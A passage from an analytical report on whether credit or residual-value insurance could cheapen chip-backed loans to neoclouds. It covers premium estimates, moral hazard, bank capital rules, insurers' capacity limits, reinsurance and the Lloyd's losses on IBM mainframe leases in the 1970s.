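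An insurer could not sell the insurance at that price, though, because it has to keep money available for years when claims are far above average, and its shareholders expect a return on that money. Suppose it holds $10 of capital for every $100 of debt it insures and needs to earn 10 percentage points more on that capital than safe bonds pay. That adds 100 basis points to the price. If commissions and running costs take a fifth of the premium, the total is about 188 basis points.

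| Part of the premium | Basis points a year |
|---|---|
| Average claims | 50 |
| Return on the insurer's capital | 100 |
| Commissions and running costs | 38 |
| Total | 188 |

The capital and cost figures are assumptions, but the required return is not excessive. Observer reports that Blackstone's funds took junior debt in the Broadcom financing at a yield above 10%. The funds lose money before the senior lenders do and have no guarantee from Broadcom.

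If insurance cost 188 basis points and closed the whole gap, the neocloud would save a net 37 to 137 basis points a year. Insurance probably wouldn't close the whole gap. Data Gravity argues that lenders charge mainly for the customer's credit and the length of the contract, and hardly at all for the chips' residual value. An insured lender would also still face the deductible, a wait for its money and a possible dispute. If insurance closed only half the gap, it would cost more than it saved.

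Insurance makes more sense for a small neocloud that would otherwise pay about 850 basis points over the benchmark. Even if it had a 10% chance of default each year, the same method gives a premium of about 250 basis points, while cutting its margin to 225 would save 625. But small neoclouds pay so much because lenders doubt that they have reliable customers, and insurers would have the same doubts.

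Chipmakers' guarantees are hard for insurers to compete with because they cost little at the start. Seligson and Barbuscia describe them in *Bond traders agonise over $70 bn of shadow credit backstops* as something like a free lunch for companies such as Nvidia and Broadcom, which can increase sales without taking the debt onto their books. Meta said in its filings that payments under its data centre guarantees were "not probable" and that it had therefore recorded no liability. An insurer, by contrast, has to hold capital from the day the policy starts, however unlikely a claim is.

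### How uncertain the price is

The average claim of 50 basis points is a very rough estimate. Each row of the next table changes one assumption and keeps the rest the same.

| Change to the example | Average claims, basis points a year |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| The lender keeps a deductible of 10% of the debt | 20 |
| Chips lose 60% of their value over three years instead of 70% | 6 |
| The chance of default is 10% a year | 100 |
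| The neocloud defaults by missing a repayment | 191 |
| A forced sale raises a third of the expected sum | 238 |

The 60% loss is the high end of Friedman's estimate that AI chips lose 40–60% of their value within three years. If they lost only 40%, the insurer would pay no claims. The last row comes from an industry estimate in UDN's *晶片難估值／AI基建搶擴張 拿GPU來融資*. Chips two or three years old normally sell for half to two thirds of the new price, but if several neoclouds failed together, lenders might recover only a third of what they had assumed.

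The timing of the default makes a large difference. A borrower that runs out of money is more likely to miss a repayment than to make one and collapse the next day, so 191 basis points may be more accurate than 50. Adding the same allowances for capital and costs would bring the premium to about 364 basis points, which is more than the gap between strong and weak borrowers.

The chance of default is no easier to estimate. In late November, markets implied a chance of more than 70% that CoreWeave would default within five years. That works out at over 20% a year, which would quadruple the average claim. That rate is too high for most of CoreWeave's chip-backed loans, because the customers behind them could keep paying even if CoreWeave failed. But the borrowers that most need insurance are neoclouds without a strong customer, and they lack this protection.

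An insurer can also underestimate claims by treating defaults and chip prices as independent. Suppose chip prices are equally likely to hold steady or to fall by a third every year. If the neocloud's chance of default is 5% in both cases, average claims come to 25 basis points. If the chance is 1% when prices hold and 9% when they fall, it still averages 5%, but claims rise to 45 basis points because 90% of defaults happen when the chips are worth less.

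Better price data would reduce some of this uncertainty. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* points out that there are few good indexes of chip rents, buyers and sellers rarely publish their deals, and no active derivatives market provides a reference for residual value. Two launches in early December 2026 began to fill the gap. S&P Global Energy started publishing daily American rents for four Nvidia chips through its price-reporting service, Platts. Compute Desk (2026) announced futures (contracts that pay according to a later price) based on its own rent indexes for the same four chips.

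Compute Desk builds its indexes from private deals for large amounts of reserved capacity, similar to the deals a neocloud's lender depends on. An insurer could offset part of its risk by taking a position in the futures that gains when rents fall. But the insurer's claims depend on resale prices, which can drop while rents hold if buyers expect a chip to become obsolete sooner. The market was also only days old, so nobody knew whether an insurer could trade enough in it to protect a large loan.

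### Nvidia's influence over the risk

Nvidia supplies depreciation data, but it also decides when to release the newer chips that make old ones less valuable and how long its software supports the old ones. Once an insurer had insured the residual value of today's chips, Nvidia could release a much better chip early and earn money from the new sales, while the insurer covered the loss in value of the old chips.

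Nvidia has reason to consider how new releases affect the value of older chips. If used chips became worthless, lenders would stop financing new ones, and the company hopes to sell through such loans for years. That incentive holds in normal times, but a rival with a better chip could force Nvidia to bring a release forward regardless of the effect on insurers, so an insurer should assume that new generations will arrive quickly. Barkr describes an annual release cycle and advises lenders to account explicitly for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in any loan longer than 18 months. A five-year policy would have to allow for several more generations after Rubin.

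An independent valuer would help with the data, though some valuers are more independent than others. Munich Re covers Barkr's liability under its warranty, so the warranty gives Barkr less reason to be careful than it appears to, unless Barkr keeps part of each loss or pays more for its insurance after a mistake. Rental data from Platts or Compute Desk, which neither Nvidia nor Barkr controls, could be used to check Nvidia's forecasts.

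Insurers could also ask Nvidia to pay a share of every loss. In the example claim, the lender would bear its $4.5 million deductible, Nvidia might pay a quarter of the remaining $4.9 million, or $1.2 million, and the insurer would pay the other $3.7 million. Nvidia would lose money if its figures were too optimistic, although $1.2 million is little compared with what it could earn by selling a replacement for $100 million of chips.

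The guarantee that Nvidia has offered under its $500 billion plan might not serve this purpose. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes it as a promise that leased chips will keep at least 25% of their original value. On the example chips, Nvidia would pay nothing until the sale price fell below $25 million. With $45 million still owed, the lender and its insurer would already have lost $20 million by then. Nvidia would therefore not absorb the first losses, although Pinsent Masons concludes that it would. An insurer that wanted Nvidia to care about ordinary losses would need it to share them from the start.

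### Careless lenders

A lender with full insurance has less reason to check whether a neocloud can repay, to watch how it maintains its servers, or to seek a good price for them after a default. Insurers usually set a deductible for this reason. In the example, the lender loses $4.5 million of a $9.4 million shortfall, which should make it choose its borrowers carefully.

The deductible works less well after a default. If the lender accepts $33.6 million for the chips instead of $35.6 million, it still loses $4.5 million, and the insurer pays the extra $2 million. An insurer can fix this by making the lender bear a percentage of the whole loss. With a 20% share in place of the deductible, the lender would lose $1.9 million at the higher price and $2.3 million at the lower one, so it would have some reason to hold out for a better offer. A policy could also combine a deductible with a percentage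 share, or require the insurer's consent to a sale.

USD.AI's arrangement with Barkr shows how insurance can replace such safeguards. Earlier loans had a "FiLo tranche", which usually means "first in, last out", a part of the loan whose holders take losses before the other investors. According to the announcement, new loans will instead have a "synthetic" version to cover costs, though future loans may still use the traditional kind to align the interests of investors with those of the partners who arrange the loans. That is sensible, because if arrangers earn fees on every loan and have no money at risk, Barkr and Munich Re depend on someone else to turn bad borrowers away.

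Insurers can also monitor the collateral themselves. Barkr says that more sophisticated chip loans let lenders check remotely that the chips work, revalue them when resale prices move, and use more of the rental income to repay debt when a borrower's results weaken. An insurer could require all three before agreeing to a policy and refuse a claim if the lender had ignored the warnings.

### Exclusions, disputes and delays

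A policy on chip prices would probably not cover every reason for a low sale price. Fires, floods and cyberattacks already have their own insurance. Outages are a separate risk, which Nvidia's rental backstop does not cover either. Parametrix's *Who backstops the backstop* (2026) warns that a single failure of power, cooling or networking can wipe out a meaningful share of a neocloud's annual operating income. This gap in coverage is real, although Parametrix benefits from drawing attention to it because it sells insurance against such outages.

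Several insurers could dispute a single default. If a cooling failure stops the customer's payments, damages some of the chips and leads to a forced sale in a weak market, the lender has to show how much of its loss each policy covers. The insurers may also dispute the cluster's condition before the failure. McNulty argues that the people who price the debt cannot see this condition. If so, a lender would also find it hard to prove that the chips had been well maintained.

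Legal restrictions may also make it hard to agree on coverage. Lenders would want protection against losses caused by a new American export rule, but an insurer that priced its policy when Asian buyers were plentiful would not want to pay for those losses.

The contract also needs to specify where the chips can be used. Tom's Hardware's *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* reports that creditors worried that SpaceX might put their collateral into orbit, where they could not repossess it. SpaceX said it would use the chips only on Earth, but it was unclear whether the signed documents included this restriction. An insurer would surely insist on having it in writing.

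Even a valid claim can take a long time to settle. The notices and checks in Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio campus are reasonable for a building, but similar delays would be expensive for chips. If the example lender had to wait six months for permission to sell, the chips would raise about $29 million instead of $35.6 million, and the shortfall would grow from $9.4 million to $16 million. Another $1.8 million of interest would go unpaid.

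The policy could avoid much of this by letting the lender sell immediately and by naming in advance who will value the chips if the two sides disagree. The insurer could also pay the undisputed part of a claim at once. A parametric policy would pay even faster, but it would sometimes pay the wrong amount.

### Bank capital rules

Insurance would be worth more to a bank if it also reduced the capital that regulators make the bank hold against a loan. Credit insurance can count as a guarantee under the Basel rules, the international standards that most countries base their own rules on. The bank must have a direct claim on the insurer, and the policy can't contain conditions outside the bank's control that might let the insurer avoid paying promptly when the borrower fails to pay.

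The structure Nvidia discussed may not meet that test, because the insurer would pay only after the lender had sold the chips. Residual value insurance fits the rules even less well, because its payout depends on the price of the chips, not on whether the borrower pays. Barkr's warranty has the further problem that the lender's contract is with Barkr, not Munich Re.

The deductible creates another obstacle. The Basel rules treat the first part of a loss as so risky that a bank which keeps it must hold capital for almost all of it. In the example, the bank would need about $4.5 million of capital for the $4.5 million deductible, compared with a minimum of about $3.6 million for an ordinary $45 million company loan without insurance. The bank would do better to ignore the policy when calculating its capital. The deductible makes lenders careful and cuts average claims from 50 to 20 basis points,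 but it could also remove the regulatory benefit of the insurance.

A policy that left the bank with 20% of every loss would fit bank capital rules more easily, because the bank could treat the other 80% as the insurer's risk if the policy met the remaining conditions. Insurers and banks would have to design the policy for this purpose and persuade their regulators to accept it. No regulator is known to have ruled on insurance for chip-backed loans. Private credit funds do not have to follow bank capital rules, so they could use a simpler policy and may be the more natural first customers for the insurance.

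## How much of this risk insurers can hold or pass on

Insurance works best when one customer's loss does not make another's more likely. A company that insures 100,000 houses against fire can predict its yearly claims fairly well, because a fire in one town rarely spreads to the next. Floods are harder to insure because one river can ruin thousands of houses overnight. Insurers therefore limit how much they cover along any river.

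Many chip-backed loans can go bad at once. When demand for computing power falls, neoclouds default, and the chips that their lenders have to sell lose value at the same time, wherever they are. An insurer therefore has to limit the total it could lose in one slump.

### One hundred loans in one slump

Suppose an insurer covers the whole shortfall on 100 loans identical to the example. At the end of the second year, each neocloud owes $45 million, and a default leaves a shortfall of $9.4 million. If five neoclouds default in a typical year, the insurer pays about $47 million.

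If each neocloud had a 5% chance of default regardless of what happened to the others, the number of defaults would not vary much. Ten or fewer would default in about 99 years out of 100, so an insurer with $94 million could nearly always pay its claims.

If half of the neoclouds default in one year out of ten and none default in the other nine, the average is still five defaults and $47 million a year, but the bad year costs about $472 million. The insurer must have that money available, even though it will not need it in most years. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, so they must prepare for slumps far rarer than this one.

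Selling more policies does not solve this problem, because in the slump half the loans default however many there are. More policies would help if the loans were unrelated. With 1,000 unrelated loans, fewer than 70 would default in 99 years out of 100, so the insurer would need about a third less capital per loan than with 100.

The slump could also cost much more than $472 million, because that figure uses the same shortfall per loan as a typical year.

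| Type of year | Defaults | Shortfall per loan | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical year, defaults unrelated | 5 | $9.4m | $47m |
| Slump | 50 | $9.4m | $472m |
| Slump, neoclouds miss their second repayment | 50 | $24.4m | $1.22bn |
| Slump, forced sales raise a third of the expected sum | 50 | $33.1m | $1.66bn |

At the premium of 188 basis points estimated earlier, the insurer would collect about $113 million in the second year, when the neoclouds owe a total of $6 billion. It would also hold $10 of capital for every $100 of debt, or $600 million. The premium and capital together would cover the $472 million of claims in the milder slump, but little more than half of the $1.22 billion in the more severe one. Doubling the capital would raise the premium to about 313 basis points, even if average claims stayed the same.

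Half is a severe assumption. Loans that Meta repays should survive a slump better than loans that depend on start-ups, and an insurer can choose a mix of customers, chip generations and repayment dates. But 100 loans would probably go to far fewer than 100 neoclouds, so one bankruptcy could put several loans in default.

Defaults can also spread without a fall in demand. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that "stress at individual firms can affect financing conditions for similar projects", according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). If a large neocloud failed because it was badly run, lenders might refuse to refinance other neoclouds, and some of those could default even if customers still wanted to use their chips.

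### How close insurers are to their limits

The number of loans an insurer can cover depends on how bad a slump it expects. Suppose it is willing to lose $200 million in a slump. If half the neoclouds default and each leaves a shortfall of $9.4 million, the insurer can cover 42 of the example loans. If the shortfall is $24.4 million, it can cover only 16. An insurer that becomes more pessimistic may therefore have already sold too many policies, even if no borrower has defaulted.

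Credit insurers were running short of capacity months before Nvidia's talks became public. In April 2026, Alex Wolfson of the insurance broker Marsh said that insurers protecting lenders against default were starting to reach their limits (Recamara, *AI data centres put insurers' capacity and credit risk under stress test*, 2026). In May, another broker, Willis, published a survey of credit insurers, which found that several are "approaching sector limits or are already full on data center exposure" (Claims Journal, *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt*, 2026). In September, Lee Harris likewise said that many large traditional insurers were at their limit for AI companies.

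Some insurers still had room to take on this risk. In October, HSBC and Barclays were reportedly seeking credit insurance on data centre debt (Duarte and Baigorri, 2026, *HSBC Seeks to Hedge Data Center Debt With Credit Risk Insurance*). Barclays has since bought some, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI bubble fears push lenders that bankrolled boom to pull back*.

More than 70 insurers now offer credit insurance for project finance (loans repaid from a single project's income), up from a handful ten years ago. Korea JoongAng Daily adds that a bank typically passes on 20–50% of a loan's risk and pays 50–70% of what it expects to earn on the insured part. On a loan with a margin of 450 basis points, the premium would be roughly 225 to 315 basis points of the insured amount. Higher premiums might attract more insurers, but lenders already give up at least half of their expected earnings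 on the insured part.

There is no known public figure for how much credit insurance is available for AI debt, but the possible demand is easier to estimate. By July 2026, companies had raised at least $334.5 billion in bonds and loans for AI infrastructure that year, nearly twice the total for all of 2025, according to The Business Times' *Hong Kong data centre loan sale shows banks limiting sector exposure*. Companies such as Meta owe much of that debt, and their lenders have little need for insurance.

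A more relevant figure for Nvidia is $237 billion, the extra cover needed to bring its $500 billion plan up to the level of Broadcom's October guarantee. If half the loans defaulted and used up their cover, insurers would owe about $118 billion, roughly what the whole industry has paid for natural catastrophes in an average recent year. The plan would take years to reach $500 billion, if it ever did, and neoclouds would have repaid part of the early loans by then.

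### Why property insurance is a poor guide

Insurers publish much better figures for physical damage to data centres. The largest bundles of policies already in place cover up to $8.5 billion for projects worth up to $25 billion, Hindustan Times reports. Willis (2026), a broker, said it could arrange up to $15 billion of cover for a large data centre.

Neither figure shows how much credit insurance a neocloud's lenders could buy. Sites in Texas and Virginia are unlikely to both burn in the same year, so an insurer can use much of the same capital to support property policies on both. It can't do this with credit insurance, because a single slump can cause defaults at both. An industry that can cover $8.5 billion of damage at each of 20 sites may therefore be unable to insure $170 billion of loans. Willis found spare capacity for physical damage in July, two months after its survey had found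 credit insurers close to capacity.

The risks in property insurance are also somewhat concentrated, because about 40% of American data centre capacity is in areas prone to tornadoes and many buildings are close together. Hindustan Times' *The next big opportunity in data centers* reports that, according to the rating agency S&P, the biggest insurers will each take a "low single-digit billions" share of the risk at one site.

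Property cover has also grown quickly. Tom Harper of the broker Gallagher said insuring a $20 billion campus was almost impossible in 2023 but had become a "weekly conversation" by 2026, according to Recamara. Credit insurance could grow too, though insurers have far less experience with chip prices than with fires and storms.

An insurer that raised its limits too far could damage its credit rating. S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* warns that how insurers manage concentrations of data centre risk will be a key consideration in their ratings. Lenders want insurance from a highly rated company, so a downgrade would make the insurer's existing policies less valuable to them.

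Large cloud companies can keep some physical risk themselves, and some do so through small insurance companies they own, called captives. A neocloud has too little money to do the same for its loans. Nvidia could afford a captive, but a policy from an insurer Nvidia owned would be much like another Nvidia guarantee.

### Sharing the loss in layers

Insurers can cover more by dividing a large loss into layers. Each group of insurers covers one layer and pays only after the loss has used up the layer below, up to an agreed amount. Wolfson said brokers were working on such cover for banks and private credit funds, including policies on whole portfolios of loans.

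The table shows an invented arrangement for the 100 example loans.

| Who pays | Part of the year's loss | Slump of $472m | Slump of $1.22bn | Slump of $1.66bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders | First $50m | $50m | $50m | $50m |
| Insurers of the lower layer | Next $200m | $200m | $200m | $200m |
| Insurers of the upper layer | Next $250m | $222m | $250m | $250m |
| Outside investors | Next $500m | $0 | $500m | $500m |
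| Lenders | Everything above $1bn | $0 | $222m | $657m |

The lenders bear the first losses and any above the insurance limit. In a typical year they would pay the whole $47 million themselves, so the insurance would protect them only in a bad year. In the worst slump they would still lose $707 million, more than 40% of the total.

Several insurers usually split each layer, and each is normally liable only for its own part. If an insurer with 10% of the lower layer went bankrupt during the slump, the lenders could lose up to $20 million, because the layer's other insurers would not have to cover its part. The insurers of the upper layer would not have to pay sooner either, unless their contract said so.

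Sharing the risk also makes claims significantly more complex, according to the law firm Bracewell's *Data Center Insurance Boom May Obscure Claims Difficulty* (2026), which accepts that sharing is a practical necessity for a $30 billion data centre. With chip-backed loans, an insurer in the upper layer would have a reason to argue that the lenders had sold the chips too cheaply, even if the insurers below it had accepted the price. Lenders could avoid some of these disputes by having all the insurers agree in advance to follow one lead insurer's decisions.

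### Passing the loss to reinsurers

Reinsurance changes who ultimately bears a loss, but the lender still claims from the original insurer. Suppose the insurers of the lower layer reinsure half of it. In the slump, they would pay the lenders $200 million and collect $100 million from their reinsurers. If the reinsurers could not pay, the insurers would still owe the lenders the full $200 million, so the lenders would lose money only if that bankrupted an insurer.

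An insurer can instead buy reinsurance for losses above a certain amount. With reinsurance of $100 million above the first $50 million, the insurers of the lower layer would pay the first $50 million and the last $50 million of their claims, and the reinsurers would pay the $100 million in between. This costs less than reinsuring everything, but it leaves the insurers exposed if they have underestimated the slump.

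Many reinsurance contracts last only a year. An insurer that had promised to cover a five-year loan might have to renew its reinsurance four times, at the market price each time. Trade credit insurance, which covers businesses against customers who do not pay their invoices, carries a similar risk. According to Insurance Times, reinsurance for it is plentiful, but reinsurers could quickly cut back in a large downturn and leave insurers with more of the risk. An insurer of chip-backed loans could lose its reinsurance just as neoclouds began to struggle, while its policies still had years to run.

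Reinsurance can also concentrate risk that insurers have spread out. Ten insurers might each stay within their own limits but reinsure with the same two companies. Munich Re already backs Barkr's warranty, so it would have to add that exposure to any chip-backed loans it reinsured for others. That may be hard if insurers describe the same neocloud's loans differently.

### Selling the risk to investors

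Nvidia explored passing some of the risk on to hedge funds, which already take on insurance risk through insurance-linked securities. The best known are catastrophe bonds, whose investors put up money at the start and earn interest. If a specified disaster causes large losses, the insurer can use that money to pay claims.

In most such deals, the insurer bears the first losses and the investors pay only when claims pass a certain level. Once the money they put up runs out, the insurer or the lender bears the rest. A separate account already holds that money, so the insurer doesn't have to worry that the investors will fail to pay. A hedge fund that promised to pay later would be less reliable, since a slump in AI could hurt its other investments at the same time. If the fund failed to pay, the loss would fall on the insurer it had reinsured, or on the lenders if it had promised to pay them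 directly.

Insurers are already considering catastrophe bonds that would provide up to $1 billion of cover for one data centre or a group of them, according to Singh in *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds*. These bonds would mainly cover severe natural disasters such as earthquakes and hurricanes, while other proposed structures would cover cyberattacks and business interruption. S&P expects the shortage of ordinary insurance to increase the use of such securities, according to Willard (2026) in *Insurance capacity constraints for data centres to drive ILS use*.

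Credit risk would be harder to sell in this form. Investors like catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes do not depend on the stock market. A bond tied to neocloud defaults would lose money in the same slump as investors' technology shares, so investors would want a much higher return.

In the invented arrangement, investors lose their entire $500 million in the $1.22 billion slump. If a slump that bad came once in ten years, they would need $50 million a year to break even, almost half of the $113 million in premiums. They would also want a profit, and the insurers would still have to cover their own layers and costs.

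The market for insurance-linked securities is also small compared with Nvidia's plans. Hindustan Times reports that CalPERS, a large Californian pension fund, increased its holdings of these securities by about 70% in 2026, to about $2.5 billion. Those holdings equal about 1% of the $237 billion gap. Most such securities are linked to homeowners' insurance.

Banks can also sell loan risk to investors through a significant risk transfer. Duarte and Baigorri explain that investors usually deposit safe assets upfront and bear the first losses on a portfolio of loans, in return for regular payments. The bank bears any losses above the deposit. If investors deposited $300 million against the 100 example loans, they would bear the whole $47 million loss in a typical year. In the $1.22 billion slump, they would lose the whole deposit, and the bank would lose about $922 million.

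The risk can return to the banks even after they have sold it. Social Europe's *After the AI Bubble Bursts* points out that banks lend to private credit firms against their loan portfolios. If such a firm borrowed to take on the risk of AI loans and could not repay, its bank would lose money on a risk that another bank thought it had sold.

### Insurers that are also the lenders

Insurers already hold a great deal of private debt, and some of Nvidia's financing partners own life insurers. Apollo owns Athene and KKR owns Global Atlantic, according to Nvidia's August announcement on Brookfield's website. Axios expects much of the money for the $500 billion plan to come from long-term investors such as insurers and pension funds.

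An insurance group that both lends and insures can lose twice on the same default. Suppose a group's life insurer holds 10% of the 100 example loans, and another company in the group writes 10% of the insurance on them, with a deductible of 10% of the debt. In the slump that causes $472 million in losses, the lenders would bear $225 million and the insurers $247 million. The group would lose about $47 million, with $22 million from lending and $25 million from insurance, which is the same total it would have lost if nobody had insured the loans.

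Credit insurance could also encourage life insurers to lend more. If a policy raised a loan's rating to investment grade, life insurers that could not otherwise hold the loan might buy it. They would then depend on the credit insurer as well as the neocloud for repayment. If the credit insurer lost its high rating in a slump, the loan could lose its investment-grade rating too, and life insurers might have to hold more capital against the loan or sell it.

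American life insurers have about 35% of their balance sheets in private lending, according to an estimate by the rating agency Moody's, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Investors pull funds from private credit as tech markets wobble* (2026). S&P puts private credit at 11% of major European insurers' investments, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Private credit makes up 11pc of major European insurers’ portfolios* (2026). S&P considers this exposure relatively safe because much of it is related to mortgages.

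AI companies accounted for more than a third of private credit deals in 2025, compared with 17% over the previous five years, according to figures from the Financial Stability Board, a group of regulators from major economies, in Eastern Eye's *Fresh regulator warnings deepen bubble fears around AI credit boom*. AI companies probably make up a smaller share of insurers' private loans, because insurers still hold many older loans and mortgages. But that share should rise if insurers keep buying what private credit firms now produce. In a survey by Marsh, 57% of insurers planned to increase their private credit holdings over the next one to two years, up from 32% in 2024, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *More than half of insurers set to increase private credit exposure* (2026).

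An insurer may judge loans less carefully if its owner is an investment firm that earns fees for arranging them, because the firm can use the insurer as a ready buyer. The firm would suffer if its insurer failed, so it has some reason to be careful, but policyholders bear part of the risk and have no say in which loans the insurer buys.

Some insurers are more cautious. Jean-Baptiste Tricot, the chief investment officer of the French insurer AXA, said in late 2025 that the company wanted to avoid "financing technological gambles", including data centres built for a single customer or technology. AXA's private credit portfolio was 84% investment grade, according to the Business Times' *Axa warns on data centre ‘gambles’ as private credit risks rise*. AXA's approach would exclude many neocloud loans, which often depend on one customer and usually on one chipmaker.

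### What supervisors have said

Supervisors have mostly warned about insurers' investments rather than their credit insurance. Jonathan Dixon, secretary general of the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, said that insurers might have to sell private assets cheaply in a crisis, which could destabilise markets. GlobalCapital's *Life insurers’ love of private assets risks sudden shocks* reports that he also warned that life insurers might have to take back risks they had passed to others. A life insurer could then face larger obligations to its policyholders while its loans to neoclouds were losing value.

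The association still considers the industry sound. In its July 2026 report, it found strong capital and stable liquidity, meaning insurers could readily find cash to pay claims (*Global Insurance Industry Demonstrates Stability Amid Uncertainty*). Its measure of the risk that large insurers pose to the financial system rose slightly during 2025, partly because insurers had closer links with financial markets.

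The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is concerned that insurers and pension funds increasingly rely on the same asset managers. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) warn in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* that this makes them more likely to sell at the same time. In chip-backed lending, one manager could buy parts of the same loan for several insurers. Each insurer might think its portfolio was well spread, but if they sold at the same time, they would all be trying to sell the same debt.

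Vamvakidis and Wu also describe 14 circular deals since 2023, in which AI companies received about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised revenue. If one of the main companies got into trouble, the others could lose expected revenue and their lenders could lose money. Because of such deals, a credit insurer that covers two neoclouds with different customers may still be relying on the same source of money for both.

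The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in its *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026. It said stress was increasingly likely to spread from one area to another and that several weaknesses in the financial system could cause trouble at once. Insurers set limits for this situation, but a limit works only if the insurer can see which of its policies and investments depend on the same companies.

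Banks' exposure is easier to measure and, in the euro zone, still small. Canepa and Koranyi report in *Euro zone banks’ data centre exposure small but growing, ECB says* that Claudia Buch, the European Central Bank's top supervisor, put data centres at 1.2–1.3% of banks' lending and other exposure to companies. Only 12 banks had material exposure to AI-related private credit, though the amounts were growing fast. No supervisor is known to have published a comparable figure for credit insurance on AI debt.

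In one of the IMF's proposals, Vamvakidis and Wu recommend that regulators consider capital and concentration requirements for banks' exposure to AI and private credit. A bank that reached its limit could buy credit insurance and, if the rules counted the policy as reducing its exposure, start lending again. Insurers would then hold more of the risk, and their supervisors would need the missing figure to know how much they already had.

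## Earlier insurance of computers and aircraft

Insurers have taken on similar risks before. In the 1970s, underwriters at Lloyd's of London, a market in which groups of investors share insurance risks, covered companies that leased out IBM mainframes, the large computers that businesses then used for their accounts and records. The underwriters lost about $400 million. Since 2017, other insurers have covered more than $11 billion of loans on new aircraft, and no comparable loss has become public. Nvidia's chips lose value more like the mainframes did than like aircraft do, although the company compares them with aircraft.

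### Insuring leases on IBM mainframes

Leasing companies bought IBM's computers mostly with borrowed money and rented them to businesses. Customers wanted to be able to return a machine after about four years, but the leasing companies could offer low rents only if they had longer to recover the cost. An American banking rule, Regulation Y, also stopped banks from lending in the hope of finding a second customer. The first customer's promised rents had to cover about 80% of the deal.

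Charles Christopher ran a small leasing company in Dallas called Surety Industries. In late 1973, he and Peter Nottage, a Lloyd's broker, found a way to insure computer leases, according to Hesh Wiener's article *The Loss Generation* in the computer magazine Datamation (1981). Lloyd's would cover the leasing company's loss if a customer ended a lease early or did not renew it. That promise let a bank finance a four-year lease almost as if it were a seven-year one. Surety got the first policy in 1974, and larger rivals such as Itel soon bought the same cover.

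Unlike the credit insurance that Nvidia discussed, these policies could pay even if nobody had defaulted. They covered the risk that a customer would return a computer and the leasing company could not rent it out again for enough money. Some chip-backed loans carry the same risk. CoreWeave's August loan, for instance, runs about two years longer than its average customer contract.

Lloyd's charged Surety $120,000, or 2%, for up to $6 million of cover over five years. Itel paid about $8.6 million for nearly $380 million of cover, and the most expensive policies cost 5–6%. The estimated premium for the example loan, 188 basis points a year, would total $4.2 million over five years, or 5.6% of the $75 million borrowed. That is near the top of the Lloyd's range, although the cover is narrower.

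Before setting its prices, Lloyd's had looked at IBM's previous generation of computers, the System/360, which had lost value more slowly than the insured machines later did. Nvidia uses the A100's history in much the same way today. Wiener also writes that Lloyd's on one side, and the banks and leasing companies on the other, each acted as if the other side understood the computer market.

### How IBM's new machines caused the losses

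In January 1979 IBM announced the 4300 series, which did more work for the money and cost much less to power, cool and maintain. Many of the insured leases dated from 1975 to 1977, so customers were becoming free to leave them just as these better computers went on sale. Some customers returned their old computers, and others would keep them only at a much lower rent.

| IBM computer | Price when new | Used price, early 1981 | Monthly rent when new | Monthly rent, early 1981 |
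|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370/168 | About $4 million, mid-1970s | Well under $400,000 | Over $80,000 | Under $20,000 |
| 370/148 | About $750,000, 1977 | Under $35,000 | $12,000 | About $2,000 |

Prices fell further than rents. A new machine had cost 50 to 60 months' rent, but a used one cost only about 20 months' rent in 1981, presumably because buyers expected it to earn money for much less time.

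The 370/168 lost roughly a third of its value each year, the same rate as in Barkr's scenario for the H100. The 370/148 lost more than half each year. If the chips in the example loan lost value that fast, a forced sale after two years would raise about $17 million and leave the lender almost $28 million short, instead of $9.4 million.

Lloyd's stopped writing some of the policies in 1977 and the rest in 1978, but those it had already sold still had years to run. It first estimated its loss at $225 million. By 1980 the figure was about $340 million, according to Time's *Wrecks, fires and lawsuits*. *More historic claims*, published by Lloyd's, now puts the loss at $400 million. Lloyd's had about 18,500 members in 1980, so the $400 million averaged more than $21,000 per member. But only members whose syndicates had signed the policies bore the loss, and their personal liability was unlimited.

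Disk drives and other peripherals, which made up nearly half of the insured total, kept much more of their value than the mainframes, probably because customers could use them with a new computer. An insurer of AI chips could also cover several models, but the mix would give it less protection because customers can use either an H100 or an A100 for some of the same work.

The policies required leasing companies to make a diligent effort to find new customers. In the System/360 years, the companies had stored unwanted machines in warehouses when prices were low. Under the policies, they kept cutting rents until someone took the machines. This may have pushed down the whole market, though Wiener says nobody knows. If insurers made the lenders to several neoclouds sell chips quickly, chip prices could fall in the same way.

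Lloyd's also disputed some claims. The telephone company Southwestern Bell had leased peripherals through Surety, and a dishonest employee had handled some of its leases. Lloyd's said the employee's involvement released it from paying and offered only to return the premiums.

### What became of Itel

By 1979 Itel had written $1.7 billion of leases on IBM-compatible equipment, second only to IBM, according to Cohen's history *Itel Corporation*. It expected to claim about $310 million from Lloyd's, or 36 times what it had paid in premiums. By August 1980 it had claimed $21.5 million and received $8.4 million, and Itel and Lloyd's disagreed about the rest, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Itel struggles to stay on its feet in technological storm*.

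Itel lost $443 million in 1979, and the policies did not cover all of its problems. It had signed long-term contracts to buy IBM-compatible computers from Hitachi and National Semiconductor. Rumours about the 4300 led customers to postpone orders before IBM announced anything, but National Semiconductor refused to reduce its deliveries. Itel also had to cut its reported 1978 profit from $47.2 million to $21.5 million, blaming a lower residual value for its old computers. The Los Angeles Times' *Kunzel Completes Another Save* reports that the company also faced charges of fraud and mismanagement.

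The insurance may have helped Itel borrow too much. In July 1978, after Itel's managers told a large group of banks about the Lloyd's policies, the banks gave the company an unsecured credit line of $500 million. A neocloud with insured chip-backed loans might also find it easier to borrow elsewhere, although the insurance would not protect its other lenders.

Itel filed for bankruptcy protection in January 1981. It emerged in 1983 as a much smaller company that leased out railway wagons and shipping containers. In 1981 some insurers were still selling residual value policies on computers, but these guaranteed less and cost more than before. Many were nonetheless good enough for banks to satisfy Regulation Y.

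### Whether a fall in value counts as insurance

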